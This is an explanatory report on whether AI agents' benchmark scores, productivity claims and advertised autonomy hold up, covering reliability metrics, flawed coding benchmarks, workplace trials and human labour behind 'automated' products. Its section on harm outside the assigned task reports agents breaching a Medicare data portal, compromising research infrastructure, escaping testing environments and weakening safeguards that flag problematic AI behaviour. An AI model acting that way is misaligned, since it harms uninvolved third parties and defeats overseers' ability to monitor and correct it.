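Older figures from this research are lower. *New Paper*, a plain-language summary of the first draft by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, gives outcome consistency of 30% to 75%, based on a formula that scored any task with mixed results as zero. The corrected formula is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five of five runs succeed, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. On the corrected scale, the 15 agents range from 0.55 to 0.87.

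An agent that fails a task five times out of five also scores 1 for outcome consistency. The weakest agent on the tracker scores 0.80, higher than GPT-5.5's 0.71, because it fails most tasks every time. Outcome consistency is therefore useful only alongside accuracy.

Together, the two scores also show how far real agents are from having the same chance of success on every task. The tracker's most accurate agent succeeded in 80% of runs and scored 0.85 for outcome consistency. If it had an independent 80% chance on every run of every task, its expected consistency score over five runs would be about 0.49, and it would pass 33% of tasks all five times. Its actual scores imply that it passed between 61% and 75% of tasks all five times and had mixed results on between 16% and 23%. A buyer who took "80%" to mean that the agent can always do 80% of the tasks would still overestimate that share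 by 5 to 19 percentage points.

Reliability and accuracy can be compared only roughly because their scores use different scales. Even the weakest agent scored 0.92 for robustness, which left later models little room to improve. But some of the measured gain in reliability is a gain in accuracy. An agent that always claimed to be certain would get a Brier-based predictability score equal to its accuracy, so an overconfident agent looks more predictable when it succeeds more often. This score accounts for most of the difference in overall reliability between the lowest- and highest-ranked agents.

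The researchers raise another objection to their own argument. Reliability is improving more slowly than accuracy, but its progress isn't necessarily slow, and a straight line through their early results would reach perfect reliability in three years. They doubt this will happen, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also argue that an agent working alone where mistakes are costly would need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before consistency stopped mattering. No agent on the tracker is close to that accuracy on either benchmark. A programmer who reviews an agent's work can accept much lower accuracy.

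An upgrade can also break work that an agent used to do well. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter then it kept acting* compares models on 711 fixed office workflows. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about four points below GPT-5.5, although it beat the older model on seven of eight public agent tests. In workflows that GPT-5.5 reliably completed and GPT-5.6 Sol reliably failed, two thirds of the failures came from unnecessary actions or wrong values. Public scores are usually a better guide than this, since Toloka's ranking of 17 other models closely matched the public ranking.

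### Guessing

An agent's failures are much less dangerous if it reports low confidence when they occur. The Princeton group found that agents' stated confidence had become more accurate on average, but that on GAIA it had not become noticeably better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The tracker's most accurate agent scored 0.54 at separating its successes from its failures, and random guessing would score 0.5.

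Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures something similar for factual questions. It takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and counts how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of responding that it did not know. The firm published the figure for OpenAI's model in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* and the others in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, both in autumn 2026.

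| Model | Guessed when it did not know |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The firm calls this the "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. Suppose one model answers 80% of questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 59% of the rest. About 12% of its responses will be wrong. If another model answers only 60% correctly but gives wrong answers to 4% of the rest, less than 2% of its responses will be wrong. An ordinary benchmark would rank the first model well ahead, because it gives no credit for declining to answer.

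OpenAI's models do better than they used to. TNW reports that the rate fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, though it rose to 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra. These tests measure factual recall, so they only suggest how the same models behave as agents.

### Code that passes the tests

Tests can't check everything that matters about a piece of code. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how much automated tests miss. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, from three of the projects in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the automated tests.

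METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR therefore scored each model relative to that baseline, so a model with 34% of its changes approved would get 50%. After this adjustment, scores based on the maintainers' decisions averaged 24 percentage points below those from the automated tests.

Some rejections were about style or a project's coding standards. Others were more serious because the change broke other code or did not properly fix the reported bug. The test score had therefore overstated both how often the agents did the job and how neatly they did it.

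METR warns against treating this result as a limit on what agents can do. A human programmer usually gets comments from a maintainer and revises the work, but the agents had one attempt and no feedback. Better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. Some maintainers may also have recognised the human changes, which would raise the baseline and exaggerate the gap. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. The result also doesn't measure how much agents help in everyday work, where people correct them along the way.

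### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers remove bad problems from an older test. In February 2026, it stopped reporting scores on the newer test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: models had seen some of the answers, and many of the tests were faulty.

The company had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to look for signs that they had memorised the answers. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited one fix from the problem's ID alone. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one, the tests required a setting that the problem description did not explicitly ask for, and the model recalled it from the release notes of a later version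 of the software.

OpenAI then reviewed the 138 problems that o3, one of its older models, had not consistently solved in 64 tries. It found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). An agent that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would have scored about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. A further gain of a few points could as easily have come from remembering answers as from better programming.

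OpenAI was not a neutral judge of this benchmark because, as METR notes, Anthropic's models had led it for most of its history. But OpenAI's evidence is specific, and Epoch AI now also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### When the test makes the agent look worse

Vendors can fairly reply that bad tests also understate what their systems can do. More than a third of the problems OpenAI reviewed had tests that required details missing from the problem description. One set of tests would run only if the programmer had created a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned. Another problem came from a code change that fixed three bugs. Its description mentioned only one of them, but the tests checked all three.

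Harnesses, the software that runs the tests, can also distort scores. A missing component in the Princeton group's harness made agents fail every GAIA task that involved a particular type of spreadsheet. When the group dropped the faulty τ-bench tasks, accuracy rose significantly across the board. Caban cites a study in which simulated customers made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones.

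It is less clear how often coding agents lose points unfairly. For METR, maintainers reviewed AI-written changes that had failed automated tests on 27 problems, and the maintainers would have accepted a change for only one of those problems. This suggests work that a project would want seldom failed the tests. But 27 problems from three projects is a small sample, and a maintainer may reject a working fix because of its style.

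In February OpenAI had recommended another test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI's later audit of that test, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Many of the broken tasks had tests that were too strict. Others had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Human reviewers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all the benchmark's tasks. Leading models had reached 80.3% on the benchmark. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, so the flawed tasks were not only lowering scores.

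Newer tests try to grade code as a maintainer would. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, released one in October 2026. The test, described in *FrontierCode 2.0*, scores AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. The best score in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) is 49.1%, for Claude Fable 5.2. Scores on older tests reach 80%, but those tests apply a lower standard. The highest achievable score on the new test may also be below 100%, since METR's maintainers turned down about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted.

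## Do AI agents deliver at work what their vendors promise?

A benchmark measures an agent by itself, but at work people also have to instruct the agent, check its output and fit the result into the rest of their work. An agent can therefore score well and still save little time. For several years, few researchers measured how much time agents save at work. Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025), in *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, reviewed 84 papers on evaluating agents from 2023 to early 2025. Of these, 83% included technical measures such as accuracy, but only 30% included economic ones such as cost savings.

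Researchers who studied real work before 2026 mostly measured smaller gains than vendors or users expected, and in one well-known trial the tools slowed people down. Agents have improved so much since then that those results are a poor guide to current products. Newer studies mostly point to gains, but much of the evidence comes from companies that make the agents.

### Promised and measured gains in medicine

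An AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. Microsoft advertised its scribe, DAX Copilot, with the figure "5 minutes saved per clinician per encounter on average". Lobentanzer's February 2026 review of such promises contrasts this figure with a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which 238 physicians in 14 specialties used DAX, a rival scribe called Nabla, or neither. Nabla cut the time physicians spent in each note by 9.5%. DAX cut it by an estimated 1.7%, but the interval ran from 9.4% less time to 5.9% more, so DAX may have saved no time.

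The physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, and roughly 15% of those given one never used it. If Nabla made no difference to the other visits, it must have cut note-writing time by around 30% in the visits where doctors used it. So the tool may work fairly well when doctors use it, while the hospital gets a much smaller benefit across all visits.

In a separate study of DAX with 99 clinicians, record-keeping fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient, a saving of about 46 seconds, but the clinicians spent more time on records after hours. Saving five minutes would have meant removing nearly all of the work. Lobentanzer points out that Microsoft's figure refers to the wider workflow, whereas the trial timed only the note, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but a hospital manager who reads "5 minutes saved" is unlikely to know that.

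Doctors' impressions aren't enough to show whether AI scribes save time either. In a study of 252 physicians, 86.5% thought a scribe had reduced their documentation time, but those who thought so were no more likely to have a measured time saving. Measured documentation time did fall modestly with use. Physicians spent about 30 seconds less on documentation per scheduled hour for every additional 10 percentage points of visits in which they used the scribe. If that relationship held up to use in every visit, the saving would be about five minutes per scheduled hour.

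IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, shows how much can depend on the definition of success. IBM publicised agreement with a panel of specialists as high as 96% for lung cancer. Researchers in Korea later measured 48.9% for colon cancer, or 65.8% when they also counted treatments that Watson had listed only "for consideration". This doesn't prove that IBM's number was wrong, because the cancers were different and Korean guidelines and insurance rules differ from American ones. But a Korean hospital could not rely on IBM's number, especially for patients aged 70 or older, among whom agreement was only about 20%.

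### The 2025 trial of experienced programmers

The most cited result about AI at work comes from a trial that the evaluator METR ran between February and June 2025. In the trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on mature projects they knew well.

Each developer listed real work from a to-do list, broken into tasks of an hour or two, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each of the 246 tasks. Because every developer worked under both conditions, differences in skill between developers could not explain the result.

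The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had saved them 20%. Outside experts had predicted even larger savings, with 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists forecasting 39% and 38% respectively.

Lobentanzer attributes the slowdown to developers spending more time reviewing, debugging and integrating AI-written code than they saved by not writing it. They knew their projects thoroughly, so they had less to gain than most. But in the GitHub Copilot trial described earlier, where everyone built the same small web server from scratch, the tool helped a great deal.

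Users and experts made the forecasts, not a vendor. But vendors often support their claims with customers' testimony, and these customers were sincerely wrong about the direction of the effect.

### What METR has measured since

The slowdown is over. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who did more than 800 tasks. METR published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026).

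| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025 | 10 from the first trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025 | 47 new | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero. METR nevertheless thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, because the trial had become unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some of the keenest users stayed away. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said AI could finish some of these tasks in two hours, compared with 20 by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put people off. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their hours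 hard to record. METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound and very weak evidence of the size of the gain.

Surveys are easier to run than such a trial, but they again rely on people's impressions, which may be mistaken. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about both speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. Both answers can be true if, for example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in an hour that would once have taken a week, but the chart hardly matters to the project.

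METR doubts even the value figures. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR could look at public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, so enthusiasts may also have been overrepresented.

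In its newest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, METR asked all participants to make a program for training a model run faster, and randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Nobody worked without AI, so this is the gain from a better model, on top of whatever Opus 4.6 already provided. The experiment was a pilot on a single task with an easily measured goal, and such tasks suit agents well.

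METR has also tried to measure results for a whole company, in an 11-week study of Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative view that AI assistance explains about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

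### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether an AI agent can deliver the kind of finished product that clients hire freelancers to make. Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) built it from 240 projects that freelancers on the hiring site Upwork had already completed, including floor plans, animated advertisements, data analysis and jewellery designs. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

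| Agent | First reported | Projects completed to standard |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | First half of 2026 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |

The best score rose sixfold in under nine months. Anyone who still quotes the 2.5% badly understates what agents can do, and even the 15.8% may be out of date because OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since July. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report from July, Fable 5's first published score was slightly higher, at 16.1%, but covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test. Even if Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, it would have scored 14.6%.

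Some of the improvement comes from a better harness. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the newer setup, in which a second agent criticises each draft and the first revises it. The testers also raised the spending limit from $30 per project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 on every project, each success would have cost about $950, compared with an average price of about $630 for the human work. The real cost was lower because most projects finished under the limit. However, a client would also have to pay someone to find the one project in six that was good enough.

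Early failures were often basic. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that when the test launched, judges marked 46% of the failed projects as poor quality and 36% as incomplete, for example because a video stopped too soon. Newer failures can be harder to spot. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator alongside a crude 3D model that didn't match it. A client would have noticed the mismatch only after opening the model.

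The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human judges with an AI judge that had closely matched them on older agents. The AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human judges did. It ranked the agents in about the right order, but a vendor that relied on such a judge could unknowingly advertise an inflated success rate.

The index gives no credit for a draft that a professional could finish in an hour, although such a draft could be worth a lot. But it also leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client, which might be harder for many agents.

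### OpenAI's figures for its own researchers

OpenAI reports much higher success rates for agents it uses internally. In October 2026, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

These averages cover very different kinds of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when they watched training runs for problems, but only 25% when they wrote code that runs finished models for users. A manager who planned around 46% would expect too little of agents on the first task and far too much on the second.

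OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they learned to give agents the tasks that agents do well, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same. The researchers would still benefit, but a new customer who hasn't learned which tasks to delegate should expect a lower success rate at first.

It also matters whether "completed" allows for human help. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The same post reports that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. The definition allows for this, but readers may well take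 "automated" to mean that an agent finishes most such tasks alone, which OpenAI's agents still did not do in October.

The researchers value the agents. In a survey of 101 of them, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In interviews, they also criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". Their willingness to give up so many staff suggests the agents are of some use, but the METR trial is a reason not to treat it as a measure of productivity.

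Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The other company's figure sounds similar but measures something else, so the two percentages can't be used to rank the companies against each other.

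### A successful rewrite and a hasty release

Large code rewrites are among the clearest successes for agents at work. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, used agents to rebuild the program that runs its Copilot agent. The project produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust code in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026). One engineer, supported by a team, led most of the work and estimated the AI bill at about $120,000.

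That engineer estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. Nobody can test this, because nobody did the job the old way, and GitHub benefits from the story because it sells coding agents. The bill also leaves out salaries. Still, a team of five would probably cost well over $120,000 for a year, so the agents could have saved money even if the estimate is far too high. A rewrite is an unusually good job for an agent, because the old program already defines what the new one should do, and engineers can run both and compare the results.

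The mathematical results from an internal model that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026 were harder to check. Many came with formal proofs that a computer can check. The next day, OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others. It withdrew the three because a sign error had undermined an argument and other work that depended on it. The Rundown AI reported these details from OpenAI's revision history, which also records further fixes later that month.

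OpenAI deserves credit for recording the corrections in public. Most of the release held up, and human mathematicians withdraw papers too. But the error surfaced only after publication, which suggests the agents produced results faster than people could check them.

### Why work differs from a demonstration

Checking is a bottleneck in ordinary companies as well. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, using 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms. Both assistants and agents made programmers more productive at coding, but the firms' software output rose less than coding productivity did. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes.

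Suppose a feature takes ten hours: five to write the code, two to review it, and three for meetings, planning and release. If an agent halves the writing time but adds an hour of review, the total falls to 8.5 hours. The vendor can truthfully advertise that the agent halves coding time, although the company spends only 15% less time on the feature.

METR's maintainers often found that code that passed its tests wasn't ready to merge, and such code takes longer to review. METR (2025) had earlier examined changes by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by hand and judged none of them ready to merge.

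Other failures come from unusual requests, which a busy restaurant or airline gets every day but a demonstration normally leaves out. McDonald's spent several years testing an automated drive-through system with IBM and then shut it down. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues mention a viral video in which it added 260 Chicken McNuggets to an order. One video is little evidence of how often the system erred, but even one such error is reason enough to keep an employee standing by, whose wages reduce the savings from automation.

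Companies also have to fit an agent into the way they already work. The physicians who left their scribes switched off saved no time, however good the notes would have been. Watson's advice was less useful in Korea partly because doctors there followed different treatment guidelines. A vendor's demonstration usually avoids such problems because the vendor has prepared the data, tools and users.

The choice of tasks can raise or lower a result. Vendors demonstrate jobs that their agents do well, and OpenAI's researchers choose which jobs to hand over, both of which raise the success rate. In METR's second trial, developers kept back the jobs on which AI would have helped them most, which lowered the result. The projects in the freelance index came from work that people had sold, so neither the agents' makers nor their users picked them. The index is therefore a better guide to what an agent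 can do with an unfamiliar job, but a worse one to what a skilled user gets out of it.

Benefits also depend on who uses the tool. In a field study that Lobentanzer reviews, a company gave an AI assistant to 5,172 customer-support workers, and their productivity rose by 15% on average. Most of the gain came from newer and less skilled workers. The most experienced improved less, and the quality of their work sometimes fell. An employer with an experienced team can therefore expect a smaller gain than the average.

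Few studies last long enough to detect slow effects. Only 5% of the papers that Jafari Meimandi and colleagues reviewed tracked results over time. In one trial, students who had studied with ChatGPT scored 57.5% on a surprise test 45 days later, compared with 68.5% for the others. If workers lose skills in a similar way, they may become worse at catching an agent's mistakes, but nobody has shown this over years of office work.

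### Harm outside the assigned task

A success rate also doesn't measure what else an agent does while working on a task. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026).

One of OpenAI's agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Buyers are usually advised to start with low-risk tasks and check the results, but that could not have protected the portal's owners, who had not hired the agent or agreed to any test.

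Other incidents affected OpenAI itself. In July it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down part of its training system and, for two weeks, paused one form of training on the models it planned to release. On 20 October it reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A company may also undercount such incidents when an agent can interfere with the monitoring.

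California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that agents escaped their testing environments in at least 80 incidents, EconoTimes reported on 18 November. OpenAI has published 19 cases, but the two counts may cover different kinds of events, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI hid incidents.

Neither number can be converted to a rate, because the number of tasks the agents attempted isn't public. The total must be very large, since in October OpenAI's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Serious incidents could therefore be rare per task and still happen every month. OpenAI has also disclosed far more than it had to in some of these cases, and a company that publishes nothing will look safer whether or not its agents behave better.

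## How much of the advertised autonomy is done by people?

OpenAI disclosed that people had stepped in during more than half of its agents' successful longer tasks, but few vendors publish such a figure. Presto, which sells automated drive-through ordering, told investors that its product eliminated human order taking at a time when people were entering every order in the version it had built itself. Robotaxi companies say that people mostly just advise their cars. When a US senator asked seven autonomous-vehicle companies in 2026 how often people give this advice, none would tell him.

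### When human help makes a claim false

Almost every automated system relies on people somewhere. Whether their work makes a claim of autonomy false depends on what those people do and what the vendor promised.

| What people do | Example | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Drive remotely | Tesla staff can move a stuck robotaxi | "Drives itself" is false while they are in control |
| Answer the software's questions | A Waymo car asks if a bus is a school bus | "Drives itself" can be true, but "needs no human help" is false |
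| Complete the task | Presto's workers type in an order | "Automated" is false for that order |
| Prepare a route or demonstration | Tesla staff label video of the streets beforehand | "It drove itself here" can be true, but it is weak evidence about other streets |
| Label old recordings to train the software | Amazon staff mark who took which item | No effect, since the software still does the later tasks |

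Systems also differ in what they can do when nobody is available to help. A robotaxi that pulls over safely doesn't need people to avoid a crash, but it may need them to finish the trip. Presto's first in-house version could not process an order without a worker.

### Orders and purchases that people completed

When a customer spoke at a drive-through, Presto's software turned the speech into text. Workers in countries such as the Philippines and India read the text and entered the order. The software then spoke the confirmation, so the customer heard only a machine. According to *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, people entered 100% of orders in the version that Presto launched in September 2022. A more advanced version, which Presto began to pilot in June 2023, still needed them for about 70%.

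Presto nevertheless reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%. It counted only interventions by restaurant staff, so an order that a worker in the Philippines typed in still counted as non-intervention. In January 2023 an executive objected internally that Presto was giving investors such figures "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work". Even by Presto's definition, the average non-intervention rate for its in-house technology was 85% in December 2023.

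Presto had earlier sold only units that ran on another company's technology, and the SEC found that Presto lacked a detailed understanding of how much human help those units needed. A vendor that resells another company's system may not know how much of the work people do. Presto corrected its statements only after learning of the SEC's investigation. It settled in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC took Presto's poor finances into account and imposed no fine.

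The 70% figure may overstate how much help the newer software needed. Presto's chief executive argued in Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes* that workers stepped in too often, before the software could resolve the problem. Restaurant Dive reported that Presto later announced a version without off-site workers, which passes orders it can't handle to restaurant staff. For that version, counting only interventions by restaurant staff would be fair.

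Prosecutors allege a more extreme case at Nate, a shopping app advertised as able to complete purchases on any retail website with one tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million and told investors that the app worked "without human intervention" except in unusual cases. According to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York), the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent", and hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre made the purchases by hand.

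The prosecutors say that Saniger restricted access to an internal dashboard showing the automation rate and told employees to keep the figure secret. According to the indictment, quoted by PhilSTAR Life, customers' purchases piled up when a natural disaster hit the Philippines in October 2021, and Saniger had an employee set up a backup call centre in Romania. But The Information, a technology news site, reported on the human labour in 2022, three years before the charges (Fortune, 2025). The prosecutors' claims remain allegations, and Saniger is presumed innocent unless a court convicts him.

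### Amazon's disputed 700 in 1,000

Amazon's "Just Walk Out" shops are harder to judge. Cameras and shelf sensors track what customers take, so customers skip the till and get a receipt afterwards. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* cites a 2023 report by The Information that people had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in mid-2022, against a target of 20 to 50.

The story spread widely in April 2024, when Amazon removed the system from its US grocery stores. By then many people were repeating a cruder version, in which workers in India watched shoppers live and rang up their goods. Amazon (2024) denied this, saying that its software produces the receipts and that staff label recordings to improve the software.

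Dilip Kumar, one of the inventors of Amazon's Just Walk Out system, conceded in an interview (Del Rey, 2024, *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech*) that staff had labelled "a significant portion" of early sales in large shops. He thought 700 in 1,000 sounded high, and said staff labelled the sales afterwards to train the software. Staff also check some receipts before customers get them, usually when the software's confidence is low. Kumar called this a very small percentage but would not give the figure.

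The original reporting was closer to Amazon's account than the viral version was. The Information had reported that more than 1,000 people in India labelled footage and double-checked some transactions, as it recalled in *What’s Behind Headlines About Amazon’s 'Just Walk Out' Feature*. Amazon accepts that they do both kinds of work but disputes the numbers. An Amazon executive told Axios that the team was "way less than 1,000" people (*Amazon pushes back on perception of Just Walk Out*, 2024).

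The 700 figure is damaging only if it mostly counts receipt checks. If it mostly counts labelling for training, the software could have produced nearly all the receipts itself. Amazon's retreat from large grocery stores doesn't show which is true, because Kumar gave other reasons for it, such as shoppers wanting a running total, and Amazon was adding the system to more small shops at the time. Amazon could settle the question by publishing the share of receipts that people check.

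### Tesla's prepared routes

In October 2024, Tesla unveiled the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel, at a film studio near Los Angeles. About 20 prototypes drove around the event, and Elon Musk told guests, "The cars are just going by, with no people."

Two former employees told Reuters that for weeks before the event, staff had tested the cars on the route every night from 6 p.m. until dawn. Others spent hundreds of hours labelling kerbs and road markings in the video to prevent embarrassing mistakes. This doesn't mean that anyone was steering the cars at the event, but how a car drives on a short route after weeks of testing there is little evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar one.

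In January 2025 Musk told investors that Tesla's robotaxis, due in Austin that June, would use a "generalized AI solution" and would not need "high-precision maps of a locality". Former employees said the company spent months filming traffic lights, signs and other features in the planned service area. The labelling staff in Utah doubled to about 300 in the six months before the launch and worked mainly on Austin, according to three of them.

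Musk's statement may still be literally true, because labelled video can train the software without becoming a detailed map that the car consults as it drives. But an investor would have taken Musk to mean that Tesla could skip the local work that slows its rivals, and the employees' accounts contradict that. Reuters did not see the footage the employees described, and Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions.

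Tesla's robotaxi service has expanded much more slowly than Musk forecast, which fits the employees' accounts. In July 2025 he predicted that it would reach half the US population by the end of that year. Nearly a year after the launch, Tesla had only about 50 robotaxis in Austin. The service has spread to other cities, so the company can evidently repeat the preparation.

### What robotaxi companies disclose

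In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey wrote to Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, Motional, May Mobility, Nuro and the truck company Aurora about their remote staff. Six replied that remote staff only advise the vehicle. Aurora (2026), for example, wrote that its trucks act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so.

In its letter of 26 March, Tesla wrote that remote staff may take direct control of a car as a last resort, starting when it is at 2 mph or less and driving it at up to 10 mph. Tesla said this lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but said it had never used the tool outside training.

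A former Tesla employee's account suggests that people supervised the early Austin service more closely than Tesla describes in its letter. Reuters reported that labelling staff could see on video when remote monitors took over a car, and that other monitors sat in the front passenger seat. In the letter, Tesla describes staff who wait for a request and cannot connect to a car at will. Both accounts could be accurate if Tesla changed its practice between June 2025 and March 2026, but nobody outside the company can tell without a count of takeovers.

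Waymo published the most useful staffing figures in *Advice, not control* (2026). It had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. Each week, the cars drove more than four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides.

These numbers rule out widespread secret driving by remote staff. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, which comes to less than two minutes per ride. Each ride accounts for about ten miles, including any miles without a passenger, and ten miles takes half an hour at an average of 20 mph. Remote staff could have driven the cars for at most about 6% of that time, even if they did nothing else.

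But the figures don't measure how often the cars ask for advice. If an answer takes ten seconds, 70 people could give about ten answers per ride, but they could also spend most of the day waiting. Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen substantially and that its cars resolve most questions before anyone answers, but it gives no numbers for either claim.

The other companies' answers were no more informative on this point. Motional wrote that the share of its remote interactions involving unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% in 2022 to 6%. That suggests its cars have become better at getting around obstacles, but the total number of interactions could have risen or fallen. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, concludes that all seven companies refused to disclose how often people intervene.

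Waymo was the only company with remote staff abroad. Its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, acknowledged the overseas staff at a Senate hearing in February, and Waymo later said that about half of its assistants work in the Philippines. A signal takes a median of 250 milliseconds to travel between them and a car, compared with 150 for the American centres. Markey's office considers the extra delay a safety risk and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The delay probably matters much less when assistants only give advice, since they take seconds to answer and the car keeps driving itself in the meantime.

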